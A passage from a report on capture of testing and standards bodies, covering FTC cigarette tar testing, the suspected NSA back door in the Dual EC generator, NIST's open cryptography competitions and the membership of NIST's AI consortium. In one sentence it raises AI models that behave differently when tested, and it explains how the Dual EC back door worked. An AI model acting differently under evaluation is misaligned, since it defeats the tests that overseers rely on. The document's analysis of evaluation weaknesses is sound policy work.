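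The main weakness of sequestered tests is that they are hard for outsiders to check. TREC eventually releases its queries and judgements, so anyone can recalculate a score or dispute a judgement, but nobody outside government can do that with the photographs behind the 2019 study. Critics can examine the method and test the same products on other faces, but they must trust NIST's labels and calculations. The Health Effects Institute faced the same difficulty with private medical records and gave a second team access to them. NIST could similarly let independent auditors check the results inside its laboratory, without releasing the data.

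## Tar and nicotine testing: a measurement shaped by cigarette makers

From 1967 to 1987 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, tested cigarettes in its own laboratory. As in NIST's face recognition tests, companies supplied the product and a public agency measured it. The results were consistent, but they misled smokers who treated them as a guide to health.

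In the 1950s cigarette makers advertised tar figures without a common way of measuring them. Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history from the FTC's staff, describes the resulting "tar derby" of claims that nobody could compare. The companies agreed to stop advertising the figures in 1960. In 1964 the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and in 1966 the Public Health Service said the evidence strongly suggested that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine did less harm. The FTC then decided that smokers should have the figures, and told companies they could state a cigarette's tar and nicotine if they used one standard test, the Cambridge Filter method, and made no health claims with them.

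The FTC never required cigarette companies to advertise tar and nicotine figures. It proposed such a rule in 1970 but suspended it when five large makers and three small ones agreed among themselves to include the figures in their advertisements.

### A repeatable measurement of the wrong thing

The FTC described the procedure in a Federal Register notice (2008) when it abandoned the method. A machine draws a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. The smoke passes through a Cambridge filter, a pad that traps its particles. The laboratory weighs the particles and subtracts the water and nicotine, and the remainder is the tar.

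The FTC knew that people did not smoke the way the machine did. "No two human smokers smoke in the same way," it said in 1967, and explained that the test measured what a cigarette produced in the machine, not what anyone inhaled. The FTC wanted a fair comparison between brands, so that someone who smoked two cigarettes in the same way would get half as much tar from one rated at 10 milligrams as from one rated at 20.

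The FTC had therefore clearly defined what it was measuring, as metrologists advise. But smokers of low-rated brands tend to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they need, which researchers call compensation. The error is largest for the cigarettes with the lowest ratings, so it doesn't average out across brands.

Makers can lower a rating with a better filter, faster-burning paper or a ring of tiny holes in the filter that let in air to dilute each puff of smoke. *Reduced nicotine content cigarettes in smokers of low socioeconomic status*, a plan for a clinical trial, notes that "light" cigarettes of this kind contained about as much nicotine as regular ones, and that smokers could cover the holes to get more of it.

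A simplified formula shows how much this can matter:

tar = n × V × (1 − a) × c

Here n is the number of puffs, V is the volume of each puff, a is the share of each puff that is air from the holes, and c is the amount of tar in a millilitre of undiluted smoke. Suppose c is 0.04 milligrams for both a regular cigarette and a ventilated one.

| Cigarette and who smokes it | Puffs | Volume of each puff | Air from the holes | Tar |
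|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, machine | 10 | 35 ml | None | 14.0 mg |
| Ventilated, machine | 10 | 35 ml | 60% | 5.6 mg |
| Ventilated, smoker who covers all the holes | 10 | 35 ml | None | 14.0 mg |
| Ventilated, smoker who covers half the holes and puffs harder | 12 | 50 ml | 30% | 16.8 mg |

The smoker in the last row gets three times the rated amount, which is more than the machine gets from the regular cigarette. Harder puffing also changes how the tobacco burns, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

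Estimates of how far smokers compensate vary. *Comparative risk assessment of tobacco smoke constituents* cites a study by Ashton and colleagues in which smokers who switched brands made up about two-thirds of the difference in rated nicotine. At that rate, someone who switches from a brand rated at 1.2 milligrams to one rated at 0.6 will get about 1.0 milligrams, a cut of 17 percent instead of 50. In 1984, *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes* cited several recent studies in which smokers compensated almost completely for nicotine and possibly for tar.

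Frenk and Dar reject the idea of compensation for nicotine. They argue that smokers would rapidly increase their dose if nicotine were addictive in the way heroin is, and that smokers don't do this. But compensation requires only that smokers try to keep their dose steady, so the absence of a rapid increase is weak evidence against it.

### Cigarettes designed for the machine

By 1977 some filters had holes so close to the tip that the machine's holder covered them. Lorillard, a cigarette maker, asked the FTC to insert such cigarettes less deeply, which would have lowered their ratings. None of the six other companies that commented supported the change. Nobody, Lorillard included, told the FTC whether the new depth would be closer to how people hold a cigarette in their lips. The FTC kept the old depth, partly to keep new results comparable with earlier ones.

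Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette caused a bigger dispute. It drew in air through channels along the filter, and in 1981 it received an official rating of 1 milligram of tar. Competitors complained that the channels stayed open in the testing machine but that smokers' lips crushed or covered them. The FTC revoked the rating and, using tests by independent consultants, estimated the true figure on its scale at 3 to 7 milligrams. When the FTC sued over advertisements that still claimed 1 milligram, Brown & Williamson argued that the rating system was so flawed that it was deceptive. The court disagreed, because the company had not shown that a better method was feasible.

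Barclay's competitors exposed the problem with its filter but not the larger problem with the test method. They also sold ventilated cigarettes whose holes smokers could cover, so they had reason to attack one unusual filter and leave the method alone. They wanted equal treatment for their brands, which a test can provide even if its results mislead every customer.

Advertisers could also exploit the ratings without misstating them. In 1995 the FTC approved a settlement with American Tobacco over advertisements claiming that ten packs of Carlton gave a smoker less tar than one pack of certain other brands. The arithmetic was right on the official ratings, since 200 Carltons at 1 milligram each come to 200 milligrams, and 20 cigarettes rated above 10 milligrams each come to more. But the Carlton total is accurate only if a person smokes each one exactly as the machine does.

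The FTC concluded in July 2008 that changes in cigarette design had made it easier for smokers to compensate. This problem differs from the overfitting in the genome challenges, where developers could tune a program to known answers. A ventilated cigarette gives a low reading because the machine leaves the holes open, so the reading would be low even if the FTC kept the machine's settings secret. Hidden test data would similarly be a poor defence against AI models that behave differently when tested. A better cigarette test would copy the range of ways people smoke, including with the holes covered. Canada adopted a version of this, requiring results under both ordinary and intense smoking.

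### Company scientists on the Tobacco Working Group

While the FTC measured cigarettes, the National Cancer Institute, the government's cancer research agency, tried to make them less dangerous. Its Tobacco Working Group began meeting informally in 1968 and included scientists from the cigarette companies. Under its 1973 charter, the group was to find criteria and methods for developing "a less hazardous cigarette", and other ways to reduce the danger of smoking.

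*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history of a dental research programme of the same period, explains why the institute invited the cigarette companies. Officials believed that the companies wanted to promote safer cigarettes and had knowledge about cigarettes that the institute lacked. The companies would also have to manufacture any new design, and officials expected them to cooperate if approached positively. The case for including AI companies in testing today is similar.

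Under Gio Batta Gori, who ran the programme for the institute, the group studied more than 150 cigarette variations, mostly by painting smoke residue on the skin of mice. SourceWatch's *NCI Tobacco Working Group* reports that the companies shared the results on the understanding that nobody would publicise newly found dangers until the group reached a conclusion. Internal company documents made public through lawsuits show that the companies tried to influence the group's work. According to SourceWatch, some industry scientists wanted to prevent any flat statement that cigarettes were harmful and to keep all changes to the product voluntary.

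SourceWatch is a wiki, and an anti-smoking foundation paid for its tobacco pages, so the details call for caution. Its account doesn't establish which experiments would have gone differently without the companies. A federal judge's ruling against the cigarette makers, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), lists the group among the committees of the companies' "enterprise".

The companies' influence over the research agenda probably mattered more than their influence over any one experiment. A programme to design a better cigarette is based on the assumption that people will keep smoking. The British doctors' study had found that people who quit cut their risk of lung cancer by about four-fifths within 12 years, a larger benefit than anyone could expect from a new filter. But research on safer cigarettes gave the companies something to offer worried smokers other than advice to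 stop.

Gori believed in the project and promoted it publicly. The record of a 1978 hearing by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce includes "Toward Less Hazardous Cigarettes", an article that Gori and Cornelius Lynch had published in a leading medical journal. Gori later became a consultant to the tobacco industry, according to SourceWatch's *Gio Batta Gori*. This does not prove that his earlier views were insincere, and many public health officials at the time also thought lower tar would save lives.

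### An industry laboratory and an industry-led standard

The FTC closed its laboratory in 1987, mainly because of the cost. Peeler adds that taxpayers did not usually pay for an industry's routine testing, and that the FTC thought it could get the same information elsewhere. The Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory, which belonged to the cigarette makers' trade association, took over most of the testing. The companies had to report its results to the FTC, which published them.

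The FTC kept some control. The laboratory sought its approval for significant changes to the procedure, and a contractor, Harold Pillsbury, had almost unrestricted access, made unannounced visits and checked the data for consistency between runs and between years. These were sensible protections against false readings, but they did not address validity, because an inspector who confirms that a machine draws 35 millilitres learns nothing about how people smoke.

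Companies had more control over the international version of the method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets standards through committees of national delegates. Its tobacco committee relied on CORESTA, a research association dominated by cigarette makers, for technical work. Of the 52 people at a full meeting of the committee in 1995, only seven identified themselves as representatives of national standards bodies, and two more came from the committee's secretariat. In 1993, a Philip Morris employee wrote that the best way to work with the two organisations was to do the technical work in CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it.

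This arrangement could affect whether a product was legal. The European Community, later the European Union (EU), had decided to limit cigarettes to 15 milligrams of tar. In 1993 a Philip Morris manager wrote in a memo that Marlboros sold there had measured about 15.5 milligrams under the earlier method and about 14.5 under ISO's revised one, although the company had not changed the cigarette. The revision also had a legitimate purpose, since national methods had given tar results that differed by about 10 percent. Laboratories compared the methods extensively before agreeing on a common one in 1991. But the manager described the work as part of the company's strategy for meeting the limit.

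### Why the repair took so long

In 1983, during the Barclay dispute, the FTC asked for comments on compensation. Three health charities criticised its testing method and called for more research. Two of them, the American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society, wanted the FTC to eventually test each brand under a range of realistic conditions.

The companies disagreed with one another. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands said compensation was irrelevant to the test. Lorillard thought the data too limited to justify a change, and Liggett & Myers suggested that perhaps the FTC should abolish testing. Brown & Williamson proposed replacing exact figures with broad bands such as "low tar". Philip Morris reasonably objected that makers would then design cigarettes to sit at the top of each band.

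The FTC left the test unchanged because it saw no consensus on a better one and thought that dropping it without a replacement would be premature. There was also some evidence that the ratings were doing good. The average cigarette had yielded 37 milligrams of tar in 1954, and by 1981 brands rated at 15 milligrams or less had 56 percent of the American market. Some researchers thought this decline might explain an apparent reduction in lung cancer deaths. British figures were less encouraging. Deaths had fallen among younger men, but death rates were rising among women and the total had not changed.

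In 1994 the FTC and Congressman Henry Waxman asked the National Cancer Institute to hold an expert conference on the test method. In 1997 the FTC proposed changes based on the conference's advice. Cigarette companies argued for keeping the existing test, and public health agencies also asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. The National Cancer Institute published that review in 2001. Its expert panel examined evidence including death rates from diseases caused by smoking, and found no sign that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

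The FTC took another seven years to withdraw its 1966 guidance. Of the 36 comments on its proposal, 27 supported withdrawal and seven opposed it, including those from all four major American makers. They wanted to keep the test until regulators approved another, and Philip Morris warned of a new tar derby. The FTC replied that nobody knew when scientists would agree on a replacement. According to the Federal Register, it also found that its apparent approval of the ratings made it harder to warn people against trusting them. Companies could still state machine results as long as their advertisements were not misleading.

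The EU kept the machine test. It lowered its limit to 10 milligrams of tar per cigarette, measured by ISO's method, despite objections from health groups. Dutch anti-smoking campaigners later argued in court that the method understates what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover the ventilation holes in the filter. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule requiring ISO's method. It also held that the standards could not bind the general public until the EU published them in its official journal, but could bind companies that had access to them.

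### How much was capture?

The FTC's choice of method in 1966 looks like an honest mistake. Health officials believed that less tar meant less harm, the FTC was open about what its machine could not measure, and no available test could reproduce human smoking. The FTC wrongly assumed that if a machine ranked cigarettes fairly, the ranking would also be useful to smokers.

The companies later acted dishonestly. In a statement attached to the 2008 notice, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz pointed out that tobacco companies' own research had indicated decades earlier that lower ratings did not reduce smoke intake, and that the companies never presented this research to the FTC. Kessler ruled that they had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers and had not told regulators all they knew about compensation. The *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held the companies liable under racketeering law.

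This evidence meets much of the demanding standard that Carpenter and Moss set for proving capture. The public needed to know what smokers inhaled, the companies knowingly withheld evidence about it, and they profited from the belief that low-tar cigarettes were safer. It is harder to show how much of the delay the companies caused. Independent studies of compensation had been published by the early 1980s, so concealment explains the FTC's ignorance before then better than its inaction afterwards.

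The companies also had no formal veto. The FTC withdrew its guidance in 2008 over their objections and could have done so earlier. It waited partly because it believed it needed agreement on a new test before it could drop the old one, so anyone who wanted to keep the old test only had to prolong the disagreement. The FTC also lacked the scientific expertise to settle the matter itself, and for years it urged Congress to give cigarette testing to a health agency.

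Voluntary agreements may have helped the companies too. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a review of lessons from tobacco, describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based company. It showed that companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective, but promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments. The document doesn't prove that companies had the same motive for the American agreement of 1970, but the effect was similar, because the FTC shelved its proposed rule.

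### The five questions

In the United States, the FTC chose what to measure after public comment. An association dominated by cigarette makers did most of the technical work for the international standard. The American test was invalid even though the industry had less control over it, so a public body's right to choose the measurement is not enough unless it also checks whether the measurement is valid.

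The FTC ran the tests until 1987, and the trade association's laboratory ran most of them afterwards. The transfer created a conflict of interest, but the main fault was already 20 years old by then.

Cigarette companies could not stop the FTC from publishing a bad rating, but they could withhold their own research on how smokers compensate for lower nicotine yields, and that did more damage. For a test of a complicated product, publication rules need to cover what the maker knows about the test's weaknesses as well as the results.

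Replacing the FTC's taxpayer-funded laboratory with one funded by the industry saved public money, but the saving was small compared with the value of an independent source of expertise. To provide that expertise, though, the FTC's laboratory would have needed to study smokers as well as cigarettes.

The FTC's contractor checked the industry laboratory, and competitors checked one another's ratings. Both checks could detect departures from the test method. Researchers who measured what smokers took in found the fault in the method itself, but the FTC had no procedure requiring it to act on their findings.

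## Encryption standards at NIST: a suspect random number generator and the open competitions

Cigarette makers wanted a lenient test because they sold the product. When NIST wrote encryption standards, the interested party was another U.S. government agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA helps protect American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, and a hidden weakness in a widely used standard would make interception easier. The NSA also has more expertise in codes than anyone else, and NIST is legally required to consult it.

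In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, an NSA algorithm for generating random numbers. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. The algorithm came to NIST through X9, a standards committee for the financial industry in which companies, NIST and the NSA took part. Companies and agencies did joint technical work there much as they would in a government-convened consortium, although X9 was a private body.

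### How the generator worked

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess. Computers make these keys with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. The program keeps an internal number, its state, which changes at every step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output, so the output must not reveal the state.

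Dual EC had two fixed constants, P and Q, which were points on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can multiply such a point by a whole number easily, but for a large curve nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the multiplier. In simplified form, each step of the generator was

output = s × Q

next state = s × P

where s is the current state. Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d and get d × s × Q, which equals s × P, the next state.

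The trick works the same way with ordinary numbers. If Q is 5 and d is 3, then P is 15. When the state is 7, the output is 35 and the next state is 105. A spy who knows d and sees the output can multiply 35 by 3 to get the next state. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find d by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve that division is infeasible. A designer can avoid the division by picking d first and using it to calculate one constant from the other.

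Some such d exists for any choice of P and Q on these curves, so the dispute is about whether anybody knew it. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) comment in *Dual EC*, a history of the algorithm, that an honest designer would not have kept d, but that a generator should not have such a number at all.

### What Shumow and Ferguson showed

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They could not find the secret number d for the official constants, so for the experiment in their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they replaced Q with a constant of their own for which they knew d.

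The real generator released 30 bytes at a time and withheld 16 bits of each result. An attacker therefore had to try 65,536 possibilities, about half of which corresponded to points on the curve. Each point gave a candidate for the next state, and Shumow and Ferguson discarded the candidates that failed to predict the next two bytes. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer had the number. To repair the generator, they suggested withholding more of each result and generating a new Q for every copy of the program.

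Later work showed that the attack was practical in commercial software. Bernstein and colleagues put their own constants into widely used security programs and eavesdropped on the resulting connections. On 16 processors, the attack took at most about two seconds against one version of an RSA Security product and about three hours in the hardest case against Microsoft's. They published in April 2014. In May, Richard George, a retired NSA official, told a conference that he had challenged critics to do this and that nobody had.

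### What is documented about the NSA's role

NIST had reason to worry well before 2007. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. Anyone with that private key could use the back door. Johnson added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

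Ferguson reported the weakness to X9 in 2005. Two employees of Certicom, an encryption company, had found it by January of that year and sought a patent that covered it, but apparently did not tell the committee. The NSA told X9 that it had generated the constants in a "secure, classified way" and that devices already using them should be able to pass government validation. NIST then added instructions for making other constants, but the standard advised against using those, and only products with the NSA's constants could be validated.

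In 2006, academics found that Dual EC's output was also biased, like a loaded die, a separate fault that should have disqualified it as a random number generator. Withholding more bits of the output would have reduced the bias and closed the back door. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. When the security writer Bruce Schneier warned against Dual EC in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm.

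In September 2013 newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, reported that the agency spent more than $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. One of the programme's goals for 2013 was to "influence policies, standards and specifications" for a common kind of encryption. The article did not name Dual EC, but it described a 2006 NIST standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had found a weakness. It said that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The office of the director of national intelligence responded that countering adversaries' encryption was part of the intelligence agencies' job, and did not discuss the standard.

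That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. The deal helps explain how the algorithm came into use even though experts had dismissed it and it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

### What is inferred

No public document contains d, so nobody outside the NSA can show that the agency kept it or used it to read anyone's messages. The original standard let users mix extra data into the state, which often defeated the attack, but a revision NIST made in March 2007 made the attack work again. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* (2014), a web page by a group of cryptographers, suggests that the NSA noticed the problem and persuaded NIST to repair the back door. The official reason for the revision was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state.

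George gave an innocent explanation, which was that the NSA wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. He also said he had told the standard's writers that other users could have whatever constants they liked. His account could explain why the algorithm was in the standard, but it does not explain the ban on discussing a safer Q, and it is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA Security.

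The most likely explanation is a deliberate back door. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the public interest is clear because users needed a generator that nobody could predict, and the standard moved away from that interest at the NSA's request. The NSA's intent still has to be inferred, though the leaked documents strongly support the inference. The evidence against NIST is much weaker and points to misplaced trust in the NSA.

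### The 2014 review

NIST asked its outside advisory board to investigate. The board recruited seven experts from companies, universities and a standards body, and published their separate assessments with its own advice in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Federal rules on advisory committees prevented the seven from writing a joint report, which usefully left their disagreements visible.

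Ronald Rivest of MIT thought the standard "almost certainly" contained an NSA back door, and Edward Felten of Princeton thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately weakened the algorithm. Bart Preneel of KU Leuven thought NIST had been negligent, but lacked the evidence to say whether it had been complicit. The experts had not seen the original emails, and NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it, which gave the agency under suspicion some control over the evidence.

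The experts agreed more about how NIST had failed. Nobody on its staff at the time was an expert in elliptic curves. Kelsey had written in a draft that a passage on elliptic-curve algorithms was at "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys". NIST told the experts that it had considered whether it believed the algorithm had a back door, when it should have considered whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

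Felten also blamed the way committees work. Members of a successful standards committee compromise, and they often accept a proposal that "seems harmless" if one member is determined to have it. NIST then took too much of X9's text for granted when it wrote its own standard. Outsiders had little chance to object early, because X9 worked in private and charged for copies of its standards.

The NSA's advice still had value, despite the experts' criticisms. In the 1970s the agency had changed part of the Data Encryption Standard, an earlier government cipher, without explaining why. Academics later discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the change protected against it. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break. To benefit from the agency's advice, NIST needed people who could tell the good from the bad.

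The advisory board told NIST to hire more specialists, document its decisions openly and reject the NSA's advice when necessary. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. NIST had advised against using Dual EC within days of the 2013 disclosures, and it removed the algorithm from its draft standard in April 2014. By the time of the review, it had an elliptic curve expert and was requiring its standards to acknowledge everything the NSA contributed. That rule would have mattered in 2006, when none of the documents published with Dual EC seems to have named the NSA as the algorithm's source. NIST (2015) told the board in its reply that it had changed its "approaches, engagements, investments and processes".

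### Open competitions

NIST had already used a better method, an open international competition, to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher for people who share a secret key. It adopted AES in 2001. Rivest called AES perhaps "the jewel" among NIST's encryption standards. NIST approved Dual EC five years later, so the difference between the two standards had more to do with the procedure than with the institution.

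Anyone may submit a design to such a competition or attack the designs submitted, and the attacks continue after NIST has chosen a winner. AES-128, one version of the cipher, scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its kind on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, far more than anyone could collect, and does not work on all ten rounds.

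NIST has used the same approach to find encryption that would resist quantum computers, which could break many current methods. One of its competitions is for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. According to NIST slides (2025), the agency called for submissions in September 2022, received 50, and accepted 40 for the first round and 14 for the second. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it advanced nine to the third round and published a report on the criteria and the selection (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026).

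In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, a message to the competition's public mailing list, Liu (2025) of NIST encouraged readers to break the candidates and find errors in their security proofs. Liu explained that earlier attacks had helped the agency choose between designs and correct mistakes in them.

### The failures of SIKE and HAWK

Some candidates fail late in the process. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier competition for quantum-resistant encryption, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

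The signature scheme HAWK was one of the nine candidates that reached the third round in May 2026. In the mailing-list discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quoted NIST's view that a main challenge for HAWK and another candidate, SQIsign, would be understanding their "relatively novel security assumptions".

HAWK's security depended on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice specialist. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.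 Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to provide the intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and posted it to the public list on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). Encryption Consulting, an advisory firm, reports that NIST has since marked HAWK as withdrawn.

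### Why a public failure can support trust

In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) argues that the episode was good news because the evaluation had worked. Wetmore's employer, Entrust, sells security products, but the argument has merit. If no candidate ever failed, outsiders could not tell whether the designs were sound or the attackers had not tried hard to break them. HAWK's failure shows that capable people and machines are looking for faults, and that at least some of them publish what they find.

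It also shows that two rounds of expert review were weaker evidence of security than they had seemed. The attack affects only HAWK, not the other candidates. Still, a design that has withstood only human attackers now deserves less confidence than one that has also withstood AI models.

Public criticism alone did not stop Dual EC. Experts publicly reported its bias before NIST approved it and its possible back door a year afterwards, but it stayed in the standard until the Snowden disclosures. One difference from HAWK is that the Defense Department was already using Dual EC, which NIST gave as a reason for leaving it largely unchanged. HAWK was not in use and eight other candidates remained, so dropping it caused little disruption. The FTC faced a problem like the one with Dual EC when it kept a bad cigarette test for decades because it had no replacement.

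The other difference is the burden of proof. NIST kept Dual EC because nobody could show that the NSA had the secret number, whereas a competition candidate's designers have to show that it merits selection. HAWK's attackers also released code that demonstrated their attack, which made it hard to dispute.

### What remains secret

An open competition cannot reveal an attack if whoever discovers it keeps it secret. The NSA and its counterparts in other countries may know of weaknesses that academics do not. The NSA's role in classified AI benchmarks, which outsiders cannot inspect, raises the same problem.

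Some older choices also remain unexplained. The NSA supplied the starting values, or seeds, for a set of elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. A fixed formula turns each seed into a curve, so the NSA could not pick a curve directly. But Felten pointed out that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have found one by trying about a million seeds. There is no evidence that it did, and Preneel reports that most experts believe the curves have no back door. NIST could have avoided the question by choosing the seeds in public.

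Even the competitions are not wholly open. NIST bases its selections on internal reviews as well as public comments, so outsiders have to rely on its written reasons for part of the decision.

### The five questions

NIST allowed the NSA to choose the constants for Dual EC. In the open competitions, NIST sets the criteria and picks the winners, but any outsider can decide which weaknesses to look for, so a government agency would find it much harder to stop people from investigating an awkward question.

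Testing laboratories checked whether products implemented Dual EC according to the standard, but this could not show whether the standard itself was safe. The laboratories also sometimes missed faults in the products. One validated version of OpenSSL, a widely used security program, failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on. In an open competition, by contrast, anyone can use their own computer to attack a proposed algorithm, and others can repeat the attack.

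A 1989 agreement gave a joint working group of NIST and the NSA the right to review security techniques before publication. If the agencies disagreed, the dispute could go as far as the president, and NIST could not act until it was settled. Felten thought that if this procedure amounted to a veto, it was improper. A 2010 version dropped the dispute procedure but kept the review, which was meant to ensure that the techniques were consistent with national security. Whoever finds an attack can also delay publishing it, as Anthropic did for some weeks while it consulted HAWK's designers and gave the US government an advance copy.

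Taxpayers fund NIST's part in the competitions, which also depend heavily on outside researchers' time. Preneel warned that NIST was publishing so many encryption documents that most academics could not keep up. Ellen Richey of Visa, another of the seven experts, suggested paying independent reviewers for the most important or suspicious proposals.

In an open competition, anyone with the skill to break a candidate algorithm can test it, including people NIST would never have thought to appoint. Dual EC also had capable outside critics, but no rule required NIST to resolve their objections before publishing the standard.

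## The US AI consortium: its agreement, members and output

To take part in NIST's AI consortium, an organisation has to apply, name every employee who will participate and sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that federal laboratories use to work with outside organisations. It may not disclose results before NIST publishes them. In NIST's encryption competitions, by contrast, anyone can attack a candidate algorithm and publish what they find. Very little work by the consortium's members has appeared in public since 2023, so most of the evidence about the consortium comes from its contract, its membership and the changes NIST has made to both.

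### From the first notice to the new name

When NIST invited applications on 2 November 2023, it promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". It listed nine tasks, including benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, testing environments, and guidance on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. NIST accepted complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, which fills a consortium quickly but does nothing to ensure a balance between companies that sell AI and people affected by it.

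NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On 8 February, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a consortium of more than 200 members, which NIST described as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date.

The consortium had more than 290 members by 7 December 2024, when they first met in person, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists the five areas they had worked on: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. NIST had closed the group to new members and expected to reopen applications in 2025.

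It did not invite them until May 2026. President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order whose priorities the consortium served. In early March, Biometric Update reported, NIST sent members an amended agreement that omitted the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED article, adds that NIST used the new agreement to ask members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

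In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in America's AI Action Plan, to convene the consortium and develop measurement science that would promote AI development. In slides for an advisory committee the following March, NIST (2026) still counted more than 290 organisations under the consortium's agreement and listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its upcoming projects. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group, announced six task groups and called for new members.

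In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published that July, NIST said activities would "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped. It is unclear how much has resumed. NIST updated its member list and applicant page in October, but neither mentions any finished work.

### Who belongs

The member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 190 entries. Three universities appear twice, which leaves 187 members. NIST's first list, issued in February 2024, has 225 entries, or 222 organisations without repeats.

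The table sorts both lists by type. "Companies" includes consultancies, law firms and health providers, including non-profit ones, because they sell services. "Universities" includes their research centres. "Industry associations" are bodies whose members are mainly companies. "Other non-profits" covers research institutes, campaign groups and professional societies.

| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 |
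|---|---|---|
| Companies | 119 (54%) | 99 (53%) |
| Industry associations | 14 (6%) | 14 (7%) |
| Universities | 36 (16%) | 41 (22%) |
| Other non-profits | 50 (23%) | 31 (17%) |
| Government bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 222 | 187 |

Some classifications are debatable. MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, has both academic and corporate members. The Coalition for Health AI and LF AI & Data, an open-source foundation, are debatable for similar reasons. Counting all three as other non-profits would lower the combined share of companies and their associations in 2026 from 60 to 59 percent.

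Companies are therefore a majority, but most of them don't make frontier models. They include a tractor maker, several banks and a seed company, which are more likely to buy such models than to sell them. Like SEMATECH's members, they have a buyer's reason to want honest tests. The 2026 list includes only a few frontier developers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Their influence comes from their knowledge rather than their number.

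Only 132 of the original 222 members are on the 2026 list. Non-profits were not much more likely than companies to drop off, since 25 of 50 non-profits remain, compared with 65 of 119 companies. But the list has gained 34 companies since February 2024, including the arms makers Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX, and only six non-profits. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center are no longer listed. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for Democracy and Technology remain, so the consortium still includes likely critics of NIST.

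The total also fell by more than 100 between March and October 2026, when NIST required existing members to sign another amendment. Some members may have refused, and others may not have finished the paperwork. The lists don't include reasons, so the fall is not good evidence of a protest.

### The 2023 agreement, clause by clause

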